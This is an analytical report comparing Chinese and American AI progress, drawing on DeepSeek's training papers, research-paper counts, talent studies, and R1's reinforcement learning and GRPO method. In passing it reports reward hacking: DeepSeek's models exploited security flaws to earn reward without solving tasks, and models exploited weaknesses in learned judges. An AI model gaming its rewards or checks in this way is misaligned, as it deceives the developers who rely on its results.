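# China's progress in reinforcement learning, language modelling and computer vision, judged against what the most advanced AI systems need

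## What the most advanced AI systems need, and how progress in a field can matter

Chinese companies and universities are active in reinforcement learning, natural language processing and computer vision, three fields of artificial intelligence (AI) research. A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given date. An advance in one of the three fields may help a developer build such a system, help it run one, or do neither. Reports on Chinese AI often cite these advances as a sign of how close the country is to the most capable systems in the world, so the connection needs checking case by case. Better face recognition software, for instance, can be good research and a profitable product without bringing its owner closer to a frontier system.

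### The three fields, and why frontier systems combine them

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions or answers, and the training software adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The reward might be points in a game or, more often now, a score for code that passes its tests.

Natural language processing is the study of how computers handle human language. Researchers used to write separate programs for tasks such as translation and summarising. Most of that effort now goes into language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

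Computer vision is the field of building systems that recognise, interpret or generate images and video. It includes face recognition, reading scanned forms and generating video clips from written descriptions. A company may be strong in one of these areas and do no work in the others.

Leading developers now combine reinforcement learning (RL), language modelling and computer vision in a single model. The American company Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists coding, operating a computer and reading charts among the abilities of its most capable generally available model for technical work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts both images and text, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained the model of that name on text and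 images together from the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and then improved it with RL.

The combined model can act as an agent, which means it pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. When it builds a web page, it writes the code, inspects a picture of the finished page and corrects its mistakes. All three fields contribute to this, and their contributions would be hard to separate. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a vision or RL method improves the combined model, because good results on its own field's tests are not enough.

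### How developers build and run a frontier system

American frontier developers disclose little about how they train their models. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, often disclose more, and DeepSeek's paper on V4.1-Flash covers the whole training sequence. The model is designed to be economical, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it trails the largest closed systems on expert scientific tasks and on images, so a frontier system probably needs more of nearly everything than V4.1-Flash does.

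The work starts with data. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of a word or a small piece of an image), with seven text-only tokens for every one from material that includes images. It gathered web pages, PDFs, code and captioned pictures, then removed duplicates and text with little new in it, such as poor machine translation and the output of weaker models. Its own web crawler favoured pages full of text, so the team went back to Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to find more images. All this takes storage, ordinary processors and the time of subject experts, who helped DeepSeek define good data in their fields.

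Design means choosing the internal layout of the network. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion of them for each token it writes, because its "mixture-of-experts" layout sends each token through a few small parts of the network. Design requires more researcher time than chips, at least until an idea has to be tested.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the entire collection. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V4.1-Flash, that is 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion, or about 4 × 10^24 operations, excluding the image-reading component and all later training. Researchers call such a total the training compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining needs a great many fast chips, with fast links between them because they constantly exchange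 results.

Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. DeepSeek first trains the model on worked examples and then applies RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper on the previous generation, describes applying RL to separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single final model to match them all.

Unlike the earlier stages, RL needs tasks, each consisting of a problem, a software environment to work in and a way to check the result. The check has to be robust, because DeepSeek often saw its models try to get the reward without solving the problem, sometimes by exploiting security flaws. The environments also need machines in addition to the AI chips. DeepSeek ran millions of isolated environments at once, with about 2,500 on each machine, so every million needed about 400 machines.

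Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best score on its index of general capability rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the leading laboratories' turn to RL and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing fits what developers report about where they put their effort, though the faster rise could have other causes.

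Developers run experiments at all of these stages, and the published cost of a final training run leaves them out. DeepSeek trained a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size on increasing amounts of data, to guide its choices for the large run. It also tried three ways of feeding new problems into RL. The first made training unstable and the second kept stalling, and failures like these use up chip time. The blogger scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that each new design needs a series of trial runs, so a developer that can write efficient low-level chip code can run more trials on the same hardware.

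The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model for its users. It requires arithmetic for every token, as well as memory. While a model works on a long document, it stores intermediate results for each token it has read, and these take up limited space on the chip. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what its predecessor V4-Flash needed, so a million-token document takes up about 0.9 gigabytes. Where this memory is the bottleneck, the same chips can handle roughly four times as many long documents at once.

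### Developing a system and deploying it

A developer pays for data, experiments and training to produce a model's parameters. It then pays for inference for as long as people use the model, and this cost grows with the number of users. An advance may help only with development or only with deployment. DeepSeek's memory saving mainly helps with deployment, because it makes a model cheaper to run but doesn't directly make it more capable.

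Training and inference are not completely separate, because RL involves a great deal of inference. The model has to produce millions of attempts for the training software to reward. DeepSeek alternates between generating these attempts and updating the model on the same chips, so faster inference leaves more time for updates.

Open weights also mean that a Chinese developer short of chips can create a model that is widely used abroad on other companies' hardware. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, its comparison of open-weight models, lists 27 providers that host V4.1-Flash, including the American companies Databricks and Baseten. A chip shortage still limits the developer's own service and the income from it. It would also limit a government that wanted to run very large numbers of agents at home. As scaling01 observes, the quantity and generation of a country's chips determine how many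 copies of a model it can run and how fast they work.

### What to ask about each advance

Do frontier developers need this technique or ability? Techniques and abilities call for different evidence. Every frontier developer needs a model that can read a chart, but several techniques may produce one, and a new technique may replace something that already works well enough. The best evidence that a technique is needed would be its adoption by a leading developer. Because the leaders keep their methods secret, an assessor usually has to rely on reports from open developers, which can make new techniques look less important. DeepSeek introduced no new algorithm in the post-training of V4.1-Flash, and attributes essentially all of the gains at that stage to more, better and more varied tasks and environments. If that holds elsewhere, a paper proposing a new RL algorithm deserves less weight than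 its test results suggest. However, this is one company's account, and DeepSeek already had good algorithms to build on.

It matters whether an advance originated in China or reproduces work done elsewhere. Reproducing work is evidence of skill, and it may be all a developer needs to stay close behind. Original work is better evidence that progress would continue if foreign laboratories stopped publishing. Advances often combine the two. For example, DeepSeek based part of the V4.1-Flash design on YOCO, an earlier method from other researchers.

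Chinese companies also adopt one another's methods. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, adapted DeepSeek's technique for skipping less relevant parts of a long text when it built GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a report from Beijing in early 2026 by the newsletter AI Proem, repeats a claim from people in the industry that several Chinese laboratories simply build on DeepSeek's open releases. It treats the claim as unverified and points to signs of heavy independent work, such as a further 15 trillion tokens of pretraining behind one of Moonshot's models. Even so, an assessor who finds the same technique in four Chinese models should check whether the laboratories developed it independently before counting it as four advances.

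Many promising results disappear at larger scale. For example, DeepSeek first trained the image-reading component of V4.1-Flash separately on some 47 billion pairs of images and captions, with every image shrunk to at most 224 by 224 pixels. Larger images gave notable gains during that stage but contributed little to the final model, because a later stage used high-resolution images anyway. A paper about the component alone could have reported a real improvement that hardly benefited the finished system.

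An assessor also has to ask whether the advance helps a follower more than a leader. Suppose the leader has ten units of training compute, the follower has one, and a new method halves the compute needed for training. The effect on the gap between them depends entirely on who can use the method.

| Who can use the method | Leader's compute, in old units | Follower's compute, in old units | Leader's advantage |
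|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | tenfold |
| Both | 20 | 2 | tenfold |
| Only the follower | 10 | 2 | fivefold |
| Only the leader | 20 | 1 | twentyfold |

Once a method is published, it is sensible to assume at first that both Chinese and American laboratories have it. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers, and may have found the same method earlier without announcing it. Greater efficiency therefore narrows the gap only to the extent that the leading laboratories fail to match it, which limits a popular explanation of China's progress. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, for example, Osmonbekov (2026) credits efficiency for the narrowing gap.

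The method can matter even if it leaves the ratio unchanged. If an ability takes two old units to train, the follower could not train it before the method appeared but can afterwards, even with the leader still ten times ahead. For anyone worried about what a Chinese system could do in absolute terms, that threshold matters more than the gap.

Some advantages belong only to followers. They can see from the leaders' work which directions succeed, which scaling01 gives as one reason why catching up is easier than leading. People who spoke to AI Proem described another advantage. An American laboratory might pay about $10 million for expert-labelled training data, with one or two months of exclusive use, and Chinese laboratories could then allegedly buy part of the same data for $1 million or $2 million. Several people made this claim off the record. If it is accurate, the saving exists only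 because another laboratory paid first, and it could not put the buyer ahead of the leader.

The last question is whether the developer can serve the resulting system to many users, which capability scores don't measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, compared with 33 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. But Kimi uses 104 billion parameters for each token, while V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion, so Kimi needs more than six times as much arithmetic per token. The difference in arithmetic for a whole job also depends on how many tokens each model needs to finish it.

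### The main Chinese developers, and who holds the frontier

Six Chinese developers come up most often in this debate.

- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and publishes both its models' weights and unusually detailed papers.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has a Qwen team whose current open-weight models start at sizes small enough for modest hardware.
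- Moonshot AI is a start-up that makes the Kimi models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 of July 2026.
- Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University and also goes by the names Zhipu and Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the video generator Seedance as well as language models.
- MiniMax is a smaller developer whose M3 model shared first place among open-weight models with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in June 2026, in a ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026).

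The first four are the companies behind the narrowing American lead, as Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and suggests that different firms may overtake the Americans in different areas without any one of them leading overall. The best Chinese results in video and coding may come from separate companies, so an assessor who combines them could be describing a system that nobody has built.

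The most advanced AI systems in December 2026 are American. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on an index that combines nine tests. The order changes from task to task. For example, Anthropic's own figures show Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 at automating business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

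Chinese developers lead among open-weight models, with Kimi K3.1 Pro well ahead of Tencent's Hy4 (35), V4.1-Flash (33) and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (32). They trail the overall frontier by months; in July, scaling01 estimated the gap at about five months for Kimi K3.

Scores in such rankings may not be comparable across dates, because testers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its launch in June, but by September it scored the same model at 50 on a revised index. The rankings also cover only released models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01's reading of the model's documentation, Anthropic staff had been using some version of it since 24 February. A comparison of public models can therefore set a new Chinese system against an American one that its developer has already surpassed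 in private.

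## Research papers: Georgetown's comparison of Chinese and American work

Research papers record some of the work that comes before the finished models compared in rankings. Because papers are dated and list their authors' employers, an assessor can count them by country and field over many years. One of the more careful counts is *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, published in 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so readers can now compare its findings with what happened next.

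### How CSET chose and grouped the papers

By 2022 most people accepted that China produced a large number of AI papers, but many doubted their quality. CSET therefore looked at the top 5% of AI papers by citations and at papers from 13 leading AI conferences, which matter as much as journals in this field. Citations reflect how much other researchers used a paper but take years to build up, whereas conference acceptance reflects the opinion of a few reviewers at the time.

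The count also included preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them. Private laboratories often announce results this way. One OpenAI preprint, on cases where bigger models and more data make results worse, ranked in the top 1% of computer science papers from 2019. A count limited to journals and conferences could have missed it.

To compare fields, CSET used its Map of Science, which sorts papers into clusters by the citations between them. The clusters often match recognisable research topics, without anyone having to list the topics first. A separate program labels individual papers as AI or not. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* advises analysts to use only clusters in which at least half the papers are labelled as AI, because the rest provide too little information.

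### What the study found

In 2010 Chinese researchers produced half as many top-5% papers as American researchers, but by 2019 they produced as many. At the 13 conferences, China's share of papers rose from 13% to 31% over the same period, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. Most of China's gain therefore came from other countries' shares. This is approximate, because a paper with authors in both countries counts towards both shares.

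In 2019, US-Chinese collaborations made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers. Each of these papers counts toward both countries' totals, and the totals can't show which side supplied the main idea.

CSET also checked whether Chinese researchers were mostly citing one another. Highly cited Chinese papers received 35% of their citations from outside China, and the number of foreign citations was growing, although American papers still received more of them.

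The results by field are the most relevant to frontier systems. China had a disproportionate share of the top papers in clusters on general-purpose computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses of AI, while the United States had a disproportionate share in clusters on AI ethics and safety and on new deep learning algorithms, including transformers and deep RL. The transformer is the network design behind almost all of today's language models, and deep RL is reinforcement learning with large neural networks.

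"Disproportionate" here means relative to a country's share of all top AI papers. If China had 30% of all top AI papers and 40% of the top vision papers, it would be over-represented in vision even if the United States had 45% of the vision papers. The finding describes what each country specialised in but doesn't establish who led in any field.

### Did the pattern predict the lead in language models?

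The two American specialities became central to language models, and American companies took the early lead. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced the methods in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 to the companies that introduced them. Google's methods, such as the transformer, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by those of Meta and of DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns.

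Chinese companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei had far fewer citations per author than the American leaders. The exception was SenseTime, best known for face recognition, with 37 citations per author against 26 at Microsoft and 47 at DeepMind. SenseTime is a computer vision company, so its higher figure fits CSET's results by field.

Tracing the methods developers actually used is a better guide to what frontier systems need than counting papers. But it is biased towards familiar work, because Cottier and colleagues started from a survey of language models and could only examine models with public documentation.

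The pattern of papers from 2010–2019 was a poor guide to how closely Chinese developers would follow American ones, since they are now only months behind. This is partly because the American papers on transformers were public, so anyone could build on them, and partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, after the period the data covers.

Those papers also should not get most of the credit for the American lead. American companies had more money and more chips, and they might have led in language models even with a smaller share of the research. CSET made no forecast, and a single case that turned out roughly as expected is weak evidence for a rule. Still, this case suggests that a country's research specialities are a better guide to where new methods will come from than to who will be able to use them.

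### Why counts disagree

In later guidance on method, CSET warns that publication counts depend heavily on choices that readers rarely see.

The first choice is which database to use, and CSET merges six sources, including China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large collection of Chinese-language work. Many other counts leave such work out, which lowers China's total. CSET notes in a separate brief that including CNKI can change the results.

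Analysts also have to decide what counts as AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University, found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), from Digital Science, a research technology company with its own database, put the world total for the same year at 60,000. The first total is more than four times the second, so the two sources must define the field differently.

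The citation threshold also affects the comparison. CSET's original study counted the top 5% of papers and had China drawing level with the United States only in 2019. When CSET updated its work using the top 10%, China moved ahead in 2016. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, counted only the top 1% and found 43.9% from the United States and 10.9% from China. Part of that difference comes from their citation data, which run from 2000 to 2018 and include many years when China published little.

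Studies can credit a joint paper to one country, to both, or partly to each. CSET gives every participating country full credit. AlShebli and colleagues assign a paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Other studies divide the credit among institutions.

South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes how much the method of counting papers can matter. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist, analysed more than 5,000 papers accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the three most important conferences in the field. For a widely shared chart, he gave every institution a full point for each paper it appeared on. Mainland China had about 44% of the points among the top 50 institutions, and the United States about 32%. When he instead divided one point per paper among its institutions, China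 had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

If three Chinese universities write one paper together and one American university writes another, the score is three to one under the first method and one to one under the second. A fall as large as China's suggests that its papers list more institutions on average, although the two sets of percentages may also cover different groups of institutions.

These choices can reverse a result in a single field. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, counted the top 10% most cited papers from 2018 to 2022 and found China ahead of the United States in machine learning and about equal in natural language processing. CSET used the same years and threshold but found the United States ahead in both. CSET used a different database and ranked citations within broader subject fields. It also sorted papers with a trained classifier,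 while ASPI searched for keywords, and it gave full credit for co-authored papers, while ASPI divided the credit. CSET did not establish how much each difference contributed.

International co-authorship also raises citation counts. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, against 10% of the rest. Part of this gap may arise because better researchers find foreign partners more easily. But AlShebli and colleagues compared AI papers from the same year, with the same team size and the same last-author institution, and Chinese papers with American co-authors still received more citations.

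According to CSET's update, much of China's increase relative to the United States came from papers without foreign co-authors. In 2021, papers with both American and Chinese co-authors made up 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of Chinese ones. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so China must have had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers in total.

### The size of each field, and the figures since 2024

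Most articles counted as "AI research" are not about language models. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. About 400,000 of them (32%) were on computer vision, 15% were on robotics and about 135,000 (11%) were on natural language processing. Chinese researchers leaned towards vision and robotics, while American researchers had a slight lead in natural language processing. A country that specialises in vision will therefore do well in the total whether or not its vision research helps to build frontier systems.

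The balance has shifted a little towards language. Stanford HAI counted about 118,000 papers on vision and 53,000 on natural language processing in 2024, a ratio of just over two to one, compared with three to one in ETO's data. Some of the change may be due to the two sources using different classifiers. Neither gives a separate figure for RL, although RL now accounts for much of the work that goes into a frontier model.

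The table puts several counts side by side.

| Source | Years | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlShebli and colleagues | 2000–2018 | Top 1% by citations | 10.9% | 43.9% |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | Top 10%, with a title or abstract in English | 31% | 36% |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | All English-language AI papers | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | The 100 most cited papers | 41 papers | 46 papers |

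The two Stanford rows are the most directly comparable because they use the same database and year. China has more than twice as many papers as the United States but slightly fewer of the 100 most cited. It is catching up quickly among those top papers, since in 2021 it had 33 and the United States had 64.

The figures for all papers should be read with caution, because 39% had no known country. India (7.6%) and Europe (11.1%) also rank ahead of the United States, yet no Indian or European company is competing with Anthropic or OpenAI for first place. The number of papers is a poor measure of closeness to the frontier, since it ranks the leading country fourth.

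Digital Science's figures are more favourable to China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports Digital Science's finding that China's output in 2024 matched that of the US, UK and EU combined, and that China received more than 40% of the world's citations. Stanford HAI puts China's citation share for the same year at 20.6%. Stanford's narrower definition of AI and the missing affiliations in its data may both contribute to the difference.

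ASPI has the most recent figures by field, based on counts of papers in the top 10% by citations over five years. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* reported that ASPI's December 2025 update rated China's "monopoly risk" as high in computer vision and generative AI. In its 2026 update, covering 2021 to 2025, ASPI added machine learning to the high-risk group and found that China had overtaken the United States in natural language processing, where the United States had narrowly led.

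A high rating means that a country publishes more than three times as much top research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. "Monopoly" is a misleading word for work that anyone can read. ASPI describes the tracker as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future technological level. So far, the United States leads in language models even though China has recently taken the lead in language papers. If ASPI is right about the delay between research and capability, that should change over the next few years. Watching for that change would be a better test of paper counts than CSET's data allowed.

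*AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, cites an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026 in which mainland Chinese research is the most concentrated on currently popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. Concentration helps a country improve known methods quickly, but it may be a disadvantage if the next important method comes from an unfashionable area, as deep learning once did.

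Patents show a similar split between quantity and influence. In 2024, China received 74.2% of all AI patents granted worldwide and the United States received 12.1%, according to Stanford HAI. But from 2010 to 2024, American patents received 52% of citations from later patents, and Chinese patents received 30%. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, which distorts this measure.

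The Chinese government has also given researchers a reason to publish and patent. Plaintext Group's *Understanding Chinese tech in AI research* points out that the 2017 national AI plan treats the numbers of papers and patents as measures of progress. Such incentives can raise these numbers without much change in the underlying research. Highly cited papers are harder to produce on demand, which is a good reason to prefer them as a measure.

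### The work that laboratories don't publish

A more basic objection is that the leading laboratories don't publish their best work. Stanford HAI's figures support this. Companies accounted for 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2022 and six in 2024, although they now produce more than 90% of notable AI models. The count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone appears on seven. The decline is still steep, and Stanford HAI also reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent.

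CSET included preprints, which dealt with this problem reasonably well in 2019, when OpenAI still described its main results in public. Including them doesn't help when a laboratory publishes nothing. Since the most secretive developers are American, recent paper counts probably make China look closer to the frontier than it is.

The count also somewhat understates Chinese work. Cottier and colleagues note that much Chinese AI work never appears in the academic venues they counted, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than either Microsoft or Google. But for judging progress towards the most advanced AI systems, a missing patent on a Tencent product matters less than a missing paper on how the world's best model was trained.

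### Papers as a measure of trained researchers

The best reply to the objection is that a rise in Chinese papers matters because it reflects a growing supply of researchers whom Chinese laboratories can hire. Someone who has published good work on language models can do such work again, including at a company that publishes nothing.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used a publications database to look up the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Just 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for only a year. The researchers were also more experienced than press reports suggested. Their median citation count was 249, not far below the 338 for those listed on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

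The data list 15 of the authors at American institutions in 2025, including Boston Children's Hospital, an unlikely employer for someone building language models in China. The database may have confused people who share a name. The author lists also include business staff and people who labelled data. These errors probably exaggerate the team's foreign experience, so the main finding, that Chinese universities trained most of the team, still seems sound.

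It is less clear how much the finding proves, because Zegart and Johnston studied a company that had already succeeded, and many places with well-published researchers have no such company. Frontier work requires trained people, but they also need chips, data and an employer willing to pay for failed experiments.

An institution's location is also a poor guide to where its researchers trained. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the leading AI conference. Of these, 29% had taken their first degree in China, but only 11% worked at Chinese institutions, while 59% worked at American ones. Of the 100 researchers from China in the sample who were then working in the United States, 87 were still there six years later and ten had moved to Chinese institutions. Much of China's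 early investment in training researchers therefore benefited American laboratories.

Even a few returnees can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, but a count of papers or people would give his return the same weight as anyone else's.

The larger change has been among researchers who never leave China. By the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, Chinese institutions employed 28% of the authors sampled and American institutions 42%. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, September 2026) reported that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, with Peking and Tsinghua universities at the top of the ranking. The underlying study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, treats competition between models as essentially a competition for talent.

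That goes too far, because much also depends on chips. But the trend across these counts is consistent, and it suggests that Chinese developers would have the people to try to keep advancing if American laboratories stopped publishing.

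## Reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1 and the methods that followed

Paper counts are little help in judging RL, because the large surveys don't list it separately. Individual systems are better evidence, and some of the most impressive Chinese systems before 2022 played games. Tencent built agents for *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a first version for one-against-one play. Five professionals each played it in a best-of-five match, using characters they specialised in. It won four matches 3–0 and the fifth 3–1. A full-team version followed in 2020 and won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against other top-ranked players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video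 Games* (2025).

These results have little direct bearing on today's frontier systems. Tencent's agents played a single game and practised in a simulator that always produced a clear winner. A language model has to handle tasks that nobody has simulated, and it gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on text.

Some of the techniques do recur. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists "multi-teacher policy distillation", in which one agent is trained to imitate several specialised ones, among the methods that let Tencent's system play 40 characters. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained V4 to match several expert models. The idea is older than either project, so the resemblance doesn't show that DeepSeek took it from Tencent.

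### R1-Zero: reasoning without worked examples

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the paper describing it that September. Developers had usually taught models to reason by training them to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, that skipped this step. DeepSeek gave the pretrained version of its V3 model questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct final answers, whatever its reasoning.

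For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program couldn't easily check them. It also avoided using another neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because models in large RL runs tend to find and exploit a judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking.

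Even when answers can be checked, setting up the checks takes some work. The programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate tests for 7,655 of their problems. It threw out tests that failed known correct solutions and kept those that caught known wrong ones.

The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

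Guo and colleagues see the spread of "wait" in the model's answers as a sign that it had developed a new way of reasoning. The word was almost absent early in training, and its use surged after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the change may simply be due to the higher limit.

R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it included those pages unintentionally. The experiment shows that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason at length without a separate set of worked examples, but it leaves open whether RL can create reasoning in a model whose training data contained none.

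### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and the model was poor at everyday requests. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, again starting from the V3 base.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These were correct R1-Zero answers that people and another model had rewritten.
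2. It applied RL to reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 good responses, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It applied RL again to all kinds of tasks, this time with neural networks judging helpfulness and safety.

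DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. When it trained for longer against the helpfulness judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), rewards from fixed rules came first because the model's reasoning was still fragile and had to be solid before such judges were practical.

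The table compares R1 with V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, and with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from December 2024.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad), % | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
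| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), % | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing), % | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts), % | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close in programming contests. It was well behind on obscure facts, which depend mainly on what a model picked up in pretraining. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on the mathematics olympiad and on graduate-level science, so the later training stages made the model usable but reduced some of its reasoning ability. R1 improved only slightly at fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little RL on these tasks because they take so long to check.

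DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so test conditions may have differed. Some test questions may also have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The olympiad is the best check because it took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024. R1 still scored far above V3 on it, a gap that memorised questions can't explain.

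### What the reported cost leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips for a little under 12 days.

The $294,000 figure covers only the stages after pretraining. The base model had already cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's account, or 19 times as much. The figure also excludes salaries, any failed runs and trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final runs for someone who already had the base model, the data and a recipe that worked.

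In early 2025, a developer with a good base model could use RL to add strong mathematical reasoning for about a twentieth of what the base model had cost. Once the method was public, few serious developers would have found the cost an obstacle.

### How GRPO works

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced it for a small, 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and which was the usual choice for language models when GRPO appeared.

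PPO adjusts a model according to whether its answers turn out better or worse than expected. To estimate what to expect, it trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. The value model is often about as large as the main model, so it takes up a lot of memory. Its predictions are also unreliable when the only reward comes at the end, particularly if the main model may reverse its reasoning halfway through.

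GRPO drops the value model and compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question (64 in the DeepSeekMath work, 16 for R1).
2. The training software gives each answer a reward.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
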